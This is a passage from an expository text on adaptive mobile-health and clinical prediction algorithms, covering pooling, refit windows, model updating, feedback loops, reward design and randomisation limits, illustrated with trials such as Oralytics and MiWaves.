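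The Oralytics designers compared full pooling with no pooling before the trial and again afterwards. The first simulations used data from 31 people in an earlier brushing study. That study had no prompts, so the designers had to assume plausible effects for them. Average brushing was higher with full pooling in all 12 versions of the simulation, by 0.4 to 1.2 seconds a session under the settings they later used. The lower quartile, which marks off the quarter of people who brushed least, was also higher in 11 of the 12.

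After the trial, Trella and colleagues built a simulated version of each of the 72 participants and reran the trial 500 times with each method. Average brushing was 69.72 seconds with full pooling and 69.38 seconds without pooling. With 500 repetitions, this difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is a third of a second per session, or about 49 seconds over the 70 days. The lower quartiles were nearly identical, at 43.05 and 43.02 seconds.

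The figures indicate that pooling made almost no difference to how long these simulated people brushed, although the team concluded that it was worthwhile. The difference was probably small because both methods had to keep the probability of a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8, so even opposite estimates for the same person led to fairly similar treatment.

MiWaves, the app for young adults who use cannabis, takes the middle course. Its trial lasted 30 days, so it had only 60 decisions per person to learn from. The state has three yes-or-no entries, for the time of day, recent use of the app and recent use of cannabis. The reward is a score from 0 to 3 for how much the person engages with the app. The model gives person i the weights

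θᵢ = θ_pop + uᵢ

where θ_pop is common to everyone and uᵢ is that person's departure from it. Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model. The departures average zero, and their variance, Σ_u, controls the amount of pooling. If Σ_u is zero, everyone has the same weights, as in Oralytics. If it is very large, the group provides almost no information about the individual and the result is close to no pooling.

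MiWaves updates its weights every day and re-estimates Σ_u every week, so its designers don't have to decide in advance how much people differ. But the estimate of Σ_u is unreliable while there are few participants, and the amount of pooling in the first weeks therefore depends heavily on the starting values.

### What "personalised" means when parameters are shared

The designers of Oralytics describe its prompts as personalised, which is true in a limited sense under full pooling. On the same day, two people have the same probability of getting a prompt unless their recent brushing, prompts or app use differ. By the end of the trial, each participant has supplied about 1/72 of the data, so someone who never responds to prompts has almost no influence on the shared rule for sending them.

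Full pooling is likely to work worst for people who respond unusually for reasons that the state doesn't record. Suppose prompts add 16 seconds for 60 people but subtract 8 seconds for the other 12, perhaps because picking up the phone distracts them. The average gain is still 12 seconds. The shared model will assign a probability close to 1 that prompts help, and will send them to all 72 people at close to the maximum rate. More data of the same kind will push that probability even closer to 1. If the 12 share a trait, such as working night shifts, the designers could add it to the state so that one model can treat them differently. But they would have to think of it beforehand, and each new entry adds weights that take data to estimate.

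The simulation after the Oralytics trial could not have revealed this kind of harm. Trella and colleagues built their simulated participants so that a prompt could never shorten brushing, because they considered a negative effect nonsensical. The worst immediate result of pooling there is a useless prompt. The lower-quartile results don't rule out the harm either, because the people who brush least may not be the people for whom the shared rule is most wrong. A better test would allow negative effects and compare the methods among people whose response is furthest from the average.

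Separate models can also be unfair, because they work worst for people who supply little data, such as those whose toothbrush often fails to connect. Full pooling can treat people differently depending on when they join. Oralytics chose prompts using only its prior, which was based on nine pilot users, until the first update after the 15th participant had started. Later participants got a rule that earlier participants' data had helped to improve.

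### Why designers keep the models simple

A regression with 15 weights is very small by the standards of modern machine learning. Its main advantage is that the update has a closed form, meaning that a fixed sequence of calculations gives the answer. The two formulas always give a result that anyone with the same data can reproduce, and they take very little computing, which matters for an update that has to run unattended every week of a trial. The weights are also readable, so behavioural scientists could look at the negative effect in the pilot data and object to it before the trial began. The disadvantage is that a straight-line model may misdescribe how people respond, though action centring limits the effect of such errors.

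*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes a case without a closed form. LowSalt4Life 2 is a trial of an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. In one arm, an algorithm decides whether to send a notification when someone arrives at a grocery store or restaurant. The reward is whether the person opens the app within 30 minutes.

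For a yes-or-no outcome like this, the team used logistic regression, which predicts a probability. Its posterior has no simple formula, so the software approximates it by drawing many random samples. This takes enough computation that the team updates each person's rule only twice, two and four months after enrolment. More frequent updates would also have had little new data to use, because people were expected to make only two to four such visits a week.

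Logistic regression can also fail. If the data contain only three visits in very cold weather, and the app was opened after all three, the best-fitting weight for very cold weather is infinite, a problem statisticians call separation. Gonzalez and colleagues prevent it with priors that pull weights towards zero, most strongly for combinations of conditions. They also use partial pooling, so that a new participant starts from the group's rule. For conditions that haven't come up yet, they wrote substitution rules in advance. For instance, a trial that starts in summer has no data on cold weather, so the algorithm can use the probability for cool weather until it has some.

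The number of weights grows quickly as a model becomes more flexible. A model that uses five yes-or-no facts about the situation, with one weight for each fact and one for the notification, has six weights besides its constant. Adding a weight for every pair of facts, and letting the notification's effect vary with each fact and each pair, brings the total to 31. The LowSalt4Life 2 algorithm adds these extra weights only when the data vary enough to estimate them, and only up to a fixed limit.

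In simulations, Gonzalez and colleagues compared this approach with a simple model and a full model that included every term. They measured regret, the reward lost by not following the best possible policy. When the effect of a notification didn't depend on the situation, the simple model had the lowest regret, followed by theirs and then the full model. When the effect depended strongly on the situation, the simple model did much worse than the other two, which performed about equally well. The comparison with the full model is rough because each simulation of it took more than 14 days, so the team ran it on only five simulated data sets per setting, compared with 50 for the others. That running time alone would rule out the full model for most trials.

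### When past prompts change the person

A bandit looks for the best action now, but a prompt can also change how the person responds next week. Oralytics allows for this only through the average of recent prompts in the state and the cost in the reward. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, model the change directly. In their model each person has an engagement level x, a capacity for following recommendations, which changes from day to day:

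xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + b·uₜ + c·dₜ + noise

For a single type of recommendation, u is 1 if the app makes it that day, and d is 1 if the person follows it. The number a is the share of today's engagement that carries over to tomorrow, b is the effect of receiving the recommendation, and c is the effect of following it. The higher x is, the more likely the person is to follow the next recommendation.

Suppose b is −0.4, because requests are tiring, and c is 0.6, because success is encouraging. For a person with a 40% chance of following the recommendation, asking changes tomorrow's engagement by −0.4 + (0.4 × 0.6) = −0.16 on average. For a person with an 80% chance, the average change is −0.4 + (0.8 × 0.6) = +0.08. Repeated requests gradually wear out the first person but build a habit in the second. An algorithm that counts only today's reward would ask both, because either might follow the recommendation.

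The team's algorithm, UCB-BOLD, estimates these numbers separately for each person and plans ahead. It explores by adding a bonus to the value of any action whose effects are still uncertain, rather than by Thompson sampling. The team tested it on 100 simulated patients over 730 days. They derived the patients' characteristics from a trial in which 16 office workers received prompts to stand up or walk.

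In some settings, a fixed rule or a bandit was good enough for up to about half of the patients, because one action was nearly always best for them. The other patients lost much more without planning. For the 10% of patients each algorithm served worst, regret with UCB-BOLD was typically 23% of the regret from choosing at random, compared with about 57% for the next best method and 74% for the bandit.

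The simulations gave UCB-BOLD an important advantage because the simulated patients followed the same equations that the algorithm used to predict them. Pulick and colleagues note that they did not use the office data to test whether those equations describe people better than the alternatives. The simulations also assumed that the app could observe each person's engagement every day, and they extended hourly data from at most four working weeks to two years of daily decisions.

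Still, UCB-BOLD kept its lead when the team shortened the simulations to 180 days, not far above the number of decisions Oralytics had for each participant. The Oralytics designers had avoided planning ahead because they expected the estimates to be too noisy. UCB-BOLD needed less data partly because its model had only ten unknown numbers per person, and this advantage would shrink or disappear if people's engagement followed a different pattern.

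## How often to refit, and on which data

Each weekly update in the Oralytics trial used all the data collected so far, so a brushing session from the first week counted as much as one from the day before. Weighting sessions equally makes sense if prompts work equally well throughout the trial, but people's responses to them tend to fade.

### Fading responses

In the first HeartSteps trial, the app sent or withheld each activity suggestion at random. The trial had 37 participants, according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*. Pulick and colleagues cite its 2019 results as evidence that suggestions have less effect after repeated delivery.

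A later pilot study of an exercise app, *A Theory-Informed, Personalized mHealth Intervention for Adolescents (Mobile App for Physical Activity)*, found a less regular pattern. The adolescents' heart rate half an hour after an intervention showed no change distinguishable from chance in the first week, rose in the second and was back near its baseline in the third. This is weak evidence because the analysis included only about 17 people. The P value of 0.03 for the second week matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

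The effect of prompts can fall for several reasons. People may stop noticing the prompts or find them tiresome, or they may have formed a habit and now walk without being asked. A refit that estimates only the current effect can't distinguish these causes. Pulick and colleagues cite earlier bandit models in which an action loses its effect with use and recovers it with rest. Such a model can predict that a week without prompts will help, whereas an algorithm that only discards old data can't detect the recovery until it appears in new data.

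When refitting a model, it matters whose data is used as well as which dates it covers. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* left 10 of the 37 participants out of its HeartSteps analysis because they had never interacted with the app. Gazi advises against removing disengaged people from the data used to simulate a future deployment, because the real deployment will include them. The same applies to refitting, because a model refitted only on active users will probably overestimate how well prompts work for everyone else.

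### Choosing a window

Suppose a prompt adds 12 seconds of brushing at first, and this gain falls by 0.3 seconds a day. It reaches zero on day 40, and by day 70 a prompt shortens brushing by 9 seconds. Each day the app pools data from all its users into one estimate of the effect, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and averages the estimates from the last W days.

A longer window reduces the random error, whose variance is 100/W. But the data in the window are on average (W − 1)/2 days old, so the estimate is too high by 0.3 × (W − 1)/2 = 0.15(W − 1) seconds. The expected squared error is

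100/W + (0.15(W − 1))²

| Days averaged | Squared error | Typical error in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 33 | 5.8 |
| 7 | 15 | 3.9 |
| 13 | 11 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 22 | 4.7 |
| 70 | 109 | 10.4 |

The best window is 13 days, but any length from 8 to 21 days keeps the squared error below 14, so the developers only need a rough idea of how fast the effect is fading. Using all 70 days, the app would on average estimate that prompts produce a gain of about 1.4 seconds on a day when they actually produce a loss of 9 seconds. If the effect faded ten times more slowly, the best window would be about 61 days.

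Freezing the model does much worse by day 70. Even an estimate that was perfect on day 0 is off by 21 seconds by then, a squared error of 441. But for about the first 11 days, that estimate is closer to the truth than the 13-day window typically is, so a programme that lasts a week or two may be better off with a good frozen estimate.

Fitting the model to one person's data would require a much longer window. If the pooled estimate comes from 72 people, a single person's daily estimate has a standard deviation of about 85 seconds. The best window is then about 55 days, and the typical error is 14 seconds, which is larger than the initial effect. An app that learns separately for each person can't track a change this fast.

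How often to refit is a separate decision, because the app uses each estimate until the next refit. With a 13-day window, the average squared error is 11 if the app refits daily, 15 if it refits weekly and 52 if it refits every 30 days. Weekly refitting gets most of the benefit of daily refitting and gives people time to check each refit.

The app could also fit a straight line through all 70 days and read off today's value. This would cut the squared error to about 6, because the older data help estimate the rate of decline. It works well here because the decline is linear. If the effect levelled off, the fitted line would keep falling, and the app might stop sending prompts that still worked.

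### Forgetting gradually or all at once

A forgetting factor gives each day's data a fixed fraction of the weight of the next day's, so their influence declines gradually instead of ending abruptly, as it does with a window. In the brushing example, a factor of 0.86 gives data from two weeks ago about an eighth of the weight of today's. The squared error is 11, the same as with the best window.

Change detection keeps all the data until a statistical test detects a change, then discards the older data. This suits sudden changes. Suppose the app compares the average of the last seven days with the average of the seven days before. Chance alone gives the difference a standard deviation of 5.3 seconds. If a new toothbrush sensor cuts the measured effect by 20 seconds overnight, the test will almost certainly detect it after a full week of new data. But the gradual decline of 0.3 seconds a day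 produces a difference of only 2.1 seconds, which the test will usually miss. A more sensitive threshold would produce false alarms, each of which would discard good data.

A model retrained on only the latest data can predict less well than one retrained on a sample of all past data. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, compared four strategies on glucose records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. Their model predicted which weeks would have more than three episodes of glucose above 250 milligrams per decilitre lasting at least three hours. They divided each of four datasets into six batches by date. Retraining on all past batches gave an average AUROC of 0.64 to 0.65, as did retraining on a random, batch-sized sample of past data. Retraining on the latest batch alone gave 0.60 to 0.61, about the same as never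 retraining (0.59 to 0.62).

The random sample and the latest batch were about the same size, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The difference probably came from the variety of patients, because each patient belonged to only one batch and the latest batch contained a narrow group. If conditions had changed more over the period, recent data might have been more useful.

Bilionis and colleagues also found that predictions flipped at least once between successive versions of the model for 5.4% of patients from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. They report that using only the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups. Their averages only partly support this, because the gaps in error rates between girls and boys were smallest with that strategy.

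### How much of the model to refit

A refit can update only part of a model. *Learning from drops*, a review of AI in cancer blood testing, recommends matching the extent of an update to the fault and to the amount of data. If a model still ranks patients well but its predicted risks are consistently too high, developers can change the intercept, the constant that sets the overall level. If the predictions are also too extreme, developers can rescale them. They need to re-estimate the individual weights only if the relationship between the inputs and the outcome has changed. In the walking app, the starting figure fell from 120 to 45 while the penalty of 20 per recent suggestion stayed the same. Re-estimating only the starting figure would have taken less data than re-estimating both.

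Rebuilding a model from scratch can be worse than leaving it unchanged. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, warns that developers sometimes rebuild models on small datasets, and that the overfitted results may perform poorly elsewhere. Another review, *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, found signs that models in clinical use often have no plan for updating. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that makers reported retraining on new data for fewer than 2% of FDA-approved AI devices.

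Neural networks carry an additional risk called catastrophic forgetting. Developers often update a network by continuing to train it on new data. This changes weights that the network also uses for older kinds of cases, and ordinary training does nothing to preserve its performance on those. For example, a network that has learned how people walk in summer and winter may predict winter walking badly after three months of training on summer data.

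Bayesian regression avoids forgetting as long as its posterior keeps the information from earlier data. But a regression fitted to only the last 13 days will have no data on cold weather after a warm fortnight. To limit forgetting, developers can mix a sample of old cases into each update, penalise large changes to the weights, or keep most of a neural network's weights fixed. Randomly sampling from all past batches, as Bilionis and colleagues did, is a simple way to keep old cases in the training data.

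### When users have learned the old model's errors

In many hospitals a model only advises, and a clinician decides whether to follow it. After a year or so, the clinician has some idea of where it goes wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose model predicts hospital readmissions with 95% accuracy. She has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate overall but makes errors on elderly patients, and she accepts those errors because she no longer checks these cases.

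The team tested this idea in an online game. Paid workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from a program that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and working out the answer themselves earned nothing. Always accepting the advice would earn nothing on average, so workers had to learn which objects the program got wrong, such as blue squares. After 75 of the 150 rounds, the program's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers earned more if the new version made no new errors. If it got some objects wrong that the old version had got right, workers had to learn its errors again and earned less than those whose program had not improved.

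In the game, workers found out at once whether the advice was right. A doctor may wait a month to learn whether a patient returned to hospital, so relearning could take much longer, and clinicians might never finish it if the model is refitted every month. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that even a temporary drop in performance could endanger patients.

New errors are common after an update because ordinary training ignores the old model. When Bansal and colleagues increased the training data for a model of hospital deaths from 200 cases to 5,000, its AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77. But the new model was correct in only 40% of the cases that the old one had got right, a percentage they call the compatibility score. Developers can raise this score by penalising errors more heavily during training when the old model got the case right.

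Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, adapted the score to models that rank patients. They take every pair of patients in which one had the event and the other didn't, and keep the pairs that the old model ranked correctly. Their score is the share of these that the new model also ranks correctly. It can't fall below

(old AUROC + new AUROC − 1) / old AUROC

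If an update raises a model's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85, the new model could still reverse up to 19% of the rankings the old one got right. In a test on intensive-care records, training with a penalty for such reversals raised the share of correct rankings kept by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035), with no significant loss of AUROC. This is a small gain, and the test didn't measure whether clinicians made better decisions.

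An update can also change when advice arrives. *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020) discusses a hypothetical alarm that, after retraining, warns of a patient's decline 15 minutes earlier with no more false alarms. Staff who find nothing wrong at the bedside may begin to doubt the alarm and ignore it more often, even though the earlier warning seems like a clear improvement.

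Average accuracy can also hide harm to one group of patients. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) used 78,475 emergency visits to simulate adding laboratory results to a model that predicts hospital admission. About 17% of these visits had no laboratory results three hours after arrival. The table compares the updated model with one retrained on the old inputs, when each flags its highest-risk 20% of visits.

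| Admitted patients flagged | Retrained on old inputs | Updated with laboratory results | Updated, with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Without laboratory results | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |

The update flagged more admitted patients overall but missed nearly all of those who had not yet been tested, mainly because doctors test sicker patients sooner, so the model treated the absence of a test as a sign of low risk. Untested patients were at lower risk on average, and the predicted risks for them became more accurate. But a seriously ill patient still waiting for a test now ranked below many patients who had already been tested.

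Siddappa and colleagues largely solved the problem by giving untested patients the same share of the alerts as before, which in effect sets a separate threshold for them. A compatibility penalty helped less, raising the group's figure only to 11.3%. The main results were similar at a second hospital. However, separate thresholds did not restore detection in every subgroup. Among untested Black patients at the first hospital, the model flagged 11.7% of those admitted when it used separate thresholds and 14.2% after ordinary retraining.

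Apps that send prompts without human review mostly avoid the problem of relearning, but they can still neglect a group whose data are missing.

### When the model changes its own training data

A hypothetical hospital model identifies a group of patients with a 40% risk of a dangerous complication. Staff treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%, and treatment halves this group's risk to 20%. A year later, the developers refit the model on that year's records. Only 20% of these patients had the complication, so the new model predicts a risk of 20%. Staff stop treating them, and the risk returns to 40%. After the next refit, the model predicts 40% again, treatment resumes, and the cycle repeats.

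For every 1,000 such patients, there are 200 complications in a year with treatment and 400 in a year without, an average of 300. If the developers had kept the original model, there would have been 200 every year. That model would have looked badly calibrated, because it predicted 40% and the records showed 20%. Here the poor calibration is a sign that treatment works, although it is a common reason to refit. A short window makes the problem worse by discarding the last records from before treatment.

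Lenert and colleagues warned in 2019 that successful prediction models could become less accurate when refitted, because acting on their predictions changes the outcomes used for refitting. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out what happens after many refits. Let p be the predicted risk and h(p) the risk that remains once staff have responded to the prediction. Each refit replaces p with h(p). A higher prediction leads to more treatment, so h(p) falls as p rises, and there is exactly one value at which p = h(p). The predictions settle at that value if h is shallow enough, but end up alternating between two values if the slope of h there is −1 or below.

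Suppose the staff adjust treatment smoothly, so that h(p) = 0.4 × (1 − p). Successive models predict 40%, 24%, 30%, 28% and 29%, and then barely change. The final model correctly predicts the outcome of the care that its own predictions lead to. But patients now get less treatment than they did under the first model, and their risk is 29% instead of 24%. Liley and colleagues show that a stable model does not, in general, make the best use of limited treatment. They derived these results assuming perfect estimates, so more accurate fitting doesn't solve the problem.

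Other loops reinforce an error. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only when predicted survival is above 10%, so these patients go without it and die. The next model, trained on their records, predicts 0%. Better ECMO equipment might have saved some of them, but no one can tell from the records because none of them received ECMO.

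A model's mistakes can also enter the records as diagnoses. If it flags 100 healthy people as ill and doctors accept 30 of those flags, the next model will train on 30 false cases. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) cites two papers by Adam and colleagues, one from 2020 on feedback between models and future data, and one from 2022 on updates that amplify errors.

In 2023, Vaid and colleagues simulated the effects of retraining with data from 130,000 critical-care admissions. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), one retraining cost a model that predicts death 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of surviving patients it correctly leaves unflagged. In another simulation, the hospital already used a model for kidney injury when it created one for death, and the death model lost 8% to 15% of its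 specificity. These figures depend on the simulations' assumptions about how often doctors follow the model and how well the treatment works.

Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains how one model can damage another. Using one model to prevent kidney injury also prevents some deaths, which changes the relationship that a model predicting death has to learn. One team could therefore contaminate another team's data without knowing it.

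An updating app that randomises its prompts, as Oralytics does, can compare sessions with and without one. If prompts make people brush longer, the comparison gives the app considerable protection against treating that improvement as evidence that people no longer need them. The protection lasts only while the app sends prompts in some sessions and not in others. An app that stops sending prompts altogether can't detect that they have started to work again, just as the hospital can't learn whether ECMO would now save transplant patients.

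### Keeping a refit honest

Plain refitting is safe when nobody acts on the predictions. Liley and colleagues mention a heart-surgery score that can inform patients of their risk without recommending for or against an operation. If people do act on the predictions, the developers need to estimate what would have happened if nobody had acted.

Recording who received treatment and including this in the model is necessary but often insufficient. In the hospital example, suppose staff treat 900 of the 1,000 flagged patients and leave out the 100 who look healthiest, whose true risk is 25%. The refit will estimate the untreated risk of the whole group as 25%, which is below the treatment threshold, so staff will treat none of them. If staff treat all 1,000, the data contain no untreated patients.

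Developers can also model the untreated risk, using outside evidence about the treatment. If a randomised trial has shown that the treatment halves the risk, they can divide the observed 20% by 0.5 to recover the original 40%. But if they believe that it cuts the risk by only a quarter, they get 20/0.75 = 27% and wrongly withdraw the treatment. They also need to know what proportion of patients were treated. If only 60% of patients get the treatment, chosen without regard to their risk, the observed risk is 28%, and dividing by 0.5 gives 56% instead of 40%.

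Balcarcel and colleagues describe more general methods, which they call prediction under intervention, that estimate each patient's outcome under a specified treatment, ideally from randomised data. Confounding can still bias estimates made from ordinary records, and combining old and new records doesn't solve this problem. A fall from 40% to 20% could mean that the treatment works, or that patients have become healthier and the treatment does nothing. Liley and colleagues note that telling these two explanations apart generally requires measuring each patient more often.

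A team can also keep using the old model alongside the new one. If the old model predicts a 40% risk and the new one predicts 20%, the 40% still triggers treatment, so patients whose risk fell because of treatment continue to get it. Staff can read the 20% as the risk that remains after treatment and use it to decide on further care. Liley and colleagues analysed this approach in a section that was not peer reviewed. They found that it can bring everyone towards a similar level of risk, but that the cost may be very high and that some ways of responding to the predictions make them behave chaotically.

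The most direct remedy is a randomised hold-out, a group of patients for whom nobody calculates the prediction. Their records show the risk under usual care, in which doctors may still treat them on their own judgement. If usual care in the example means no treatment, holding out 50 of the 1,000 patients leads to about 10 extra complications a year. The estimated risk will be around 40%, but its 95% confidence interval, roughly 26% to 54%, includes values below the treatment threshold. Holding out 200 patients narrows the interval to 33% to 47% but leads to about 40 extra complications a year.

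That is fewer than the average of 100 a year lost to the cycle of stopping and restarting treatment. But a hold-out harms randomly chosen people for the benefit of later patients, which is harder to justify once the model is part of normal care and doctors have good evidence that it helps. Without a hold-out, the developers may have to rely on assumptions they can't check, and a wrong assumption harms future patients. A hospital can limit this conflict by introducing a model in a few wards at a time and using the wards still waiting as the comparison. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomising whole units or hospitals where possible, but warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

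For behavioural prompts, the downside is usually much smaller, because everyone can serve as a comparison some of the time and nobody has to go without prompts for a whole trial.

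## Setting the goal and limiting experiments on patients

The reward for the hypothetical walking app is the number of steps in the half hour after each decision. Midday suggestions might add 60 steps to that half hour only because people take their usual one o'clock walk early, in which case they walk no further over the whole day.

Suppose also that 50 users share an updating version of the app. Its prior for the effect of a midday suggestion has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 60 steps, and half-hour step counts have a standard deviation of 300. Under Thompson sampling, the app sends the suggestion about half the time in the first week. After a week of typical data, the estimated probability that suggestions raise the reward is about 95%, so the app then sends them 95% of the time. All of these suggestions are useless, and more data of the same kind will push the rate closer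 to 100%.

A frozen version fitted to similar data would send a useless suggestion every day from launch. It would bother people more at first than the updating version, but the flaw wouldn't grow, and one trial that measures steps over the whole day could find it. A first-week trial of the updating version would test an app that sends about half as many suggestions as it soon will. Neither version can correct the flaw by itself, because re-estimating an effect on the reward can't show that the reward is wrong. Investigators usually can't correct it during a trial either, and Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, call such design decisions a "one-way door".

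### The reward for toothbrushing

In Oralytics, the reward is brushing quality Q minus a cost C:

R = Q − C

Q = min(brushing seconds − seconds of pressing too hard, 180)

The cost is zero if the app sends nothing. If it sends a prompt,

C = 80 × [recent brushing > 111 and recent prompts > 0.5] + 40 × [recent prompts > 0.8]

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Recent brushing and recent prompts are the weekly averages in the app's state, before rescaling.

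Dentists recommend brushing for 120 seconds, and the cap of 180 means there is no gain from encouraging people to brush for much longer. The threshold of 111 seconds was the median in an earlier brushing study and identifies people who already brush well. Missed sessions lower the average, so someone who brushes for 131 seconds at a time, the average in the trial, needs to brush at about 85% of sessions to pass this threshold. Good brushers have a lower prompt threshold of 0.5, meaning prompts at roughly half of recent sessions, because the designers expected them to tire of prompts sooner than others. The threshold of 0.8 applies to everyone.

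These penalties are large. If a good brusher has had prompts at 60% of recent sessions, another prompt must add more than 80 seconds to raise the reward. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) treat the penalty as a crude proxy for prompt fatigue, but they still judge the algorithm by Q alone.

The evidence for the two weights is weak. Trella and colleagues first set both at 100. In the pilot study, people who had recently had more prompts brushed for longer, which suggested that no penalty was needed. But the designers had little confidence in the nine-person pilot, so they compromised on 80 and 40, which did well in simulations. All 12 versions of the simulation assumed that frequent prompts make people less responsive, so the simulations couldn't test whether a penalty was needed.

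The regression can only approximate the thresholds because it has no weight for the combination of good brushing and frequent prompts, and it turns each sudden jump in the penalty into a gradual slope. Some people just below a threshold will therefore get fewer prompts than the formula implies, and some just above it will get more.

### Rewarding engagement

MiWaves uses a less direct reward. According to Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the score after each decision is:

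- 0 if the person neither opens the app nor completes the next check-in, a short questionnaire
- 1 if the person browses the app for more than 10 seconds but skips the check-in
- 2 if the person completes the check-in
- 3 if the person also reports having thought about or used an idea from the app's messages

Cannabis use is part of the state but not of the reward. Someone who uses cannabis every day, completes all 60 check-ins and thinks about the messages each time earns the maximum of 180 points, while someone who quits cannabis in the first week and deletes the app earns almost nothing. *Engagement and attrition in digital mental health* notes that leaving an app can be a sign that treatment has worked.

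The team assumed that higher engagement would lead to lower cannabis use. *reBandit* (2024), a paper on the algorithm, adds that researchers need people to stay engaged to assess afterwards whether an intervention worked. Rewarding engagement is also more practical, because people report their cannabis use in the check-ins, and a reward based on those reports would be missing whenever someone skipped one.

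Some participants' comments fit the assumption. In *It felt more real* (Ghosh, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025), 34 of the 112 people who completed the final survey volunteered that the app had made them more aware of their habits. One wrote that having to report cannabis use had led them to cut down, though another said that some messages made them feel guilty. But most of the 34 credited the check-ins or the graphs of their own data, which everyone had regardless of the algorithm. These comments are therefore better evidence for check-ins than for the prompts that the algorithm controls.

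The trial's registry entry, *An App to Reduce Cannabis Use Among Emerging Adults*, lists no comparison group, so the trial couldn't show whether the app reduced cannabis use. Because the prompts were randomised, researchers can compare cannabis use after a prompt with use after no prompt. However, participants reported their use only in completed check-ins, and prompts may affect who completes them.

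Trials of other apps offer limited support. *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2025) pooled 13 trials of apps for depression and anxiety and found a correlation of 0.16 between engagement and improvement, so engagement accounted for less than 3% of the variation in improvement. The correlation fell to 0.11 when the analysis added seven trials that had found no significant link and counted each as zero. Even these correlations may overstate the effect of engagement, because people who are getting better may find it easier to keep using an app.

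*Correlates of Engagement and Associations With Outcomes* (Mahroug, Lachance-Touchette and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of a cannabis app for young people with a first episode of psychosis. No number of completed modules was significantly linked to better results. The people who completed most modules had more education and social support at the start. Only 46 people in the analysis had the app, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. *Text message-delivered cannabis use disorder treatment with young adults* reports on a much larger trial, with 1,078 participants. The messages changed the intermediate factors that were supposed to reduce cannabis use, but had no significant direct effect on use itself.

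A short-term measure may not even predict lasting engagement. *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2023) randomised evening notifications from Drink Less, an app for heavy drinkers. A notification made people 3.5 times as likely to open the app in the next hour. But people who got no notifications kept using the app for about as long as the others, although the trial had too few participants to rule out a moderate difference. An algorithm rewarded for openings within the hour would learn to send as many notifications as its limits allowed.

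Engagement was a reasonable reward for MiWaves, a 30-day pilot testing whether people would use and accept the app. It would be a poor reward for an app that runs for years, because the algorithm could keep raising engagement without anyone using less cannabis. Rewarding reports of abstinence is also risky, because messages that make people feel guilty might lead them to hide their use. It would be safer to keep engagement as the reward, measure cannabis use separately, and suspend updates if engagement rises but cannabis use does not fall.

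### Why some prompts stay random

Oralytics and MiWaves both keep the probability of sending a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8, however strong the evidence for or against prompting becomes. Oralytics makes 140 decisions per person, so even someone who doesn't benefit from prompts gets at least 140 × 0.2 = 28 of them on average. Someone who always benefits gets at most 140 × 0.8 = 112 on average and so misses at least 28. If each prompt adds 12 seconds of brushing, missing 28 means 336 seconds less brushing over 70 days, or about 5 seconds a day.

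Many people will probably get more than the minimum of 28 prompts. When prompts have no effect, the algorithm's curve sets the probability of sending one at about 0.3, which works out to about 42 prompts. Because the model is shared, someone whom prompts don't help may get nearly 112 if most of the group benefits.

In return, researchers can learn much more from the data afterwards. Suppose they want to estimate the average effect of a prompt from the trial's 72 × 140 = 10,080 sessions. If the noise has a standard deviation of 62 seconds and sessions are independent, the standard error of the estimate depends on the probability p of a prompt:

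62 × √[1 / (10,080 × p) + 1 / (10,080 × (1 − p))]

This comes to 1.2 seconds if p is 0.5 and 1.5 seconds if p is 0.8. It rises to 6.2 seconds if p is 0.99, because only about 100 sessions are then without a prompt. An effect of 4 seconds would be clear at 0.8 but undetectable at 0.99. The limits also help anyone who later evaluates a different policy from the same records, because no single decision can have an importance weight above 1/0.2 = 5.

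### Limits for riskier treatments

A minimum probability is safe only if every action on the list is acceptable. If one of the actions is a dangerous dose, a minimum of 0.2 would give that dose to at least one patient in five. Before setting any minimum, designers of a dosing system therefore have to exclude doses that would be dangerous given the patient's other drugs and illnesses. The system then cannot learn whether an excluded dose would have been best for some patients.

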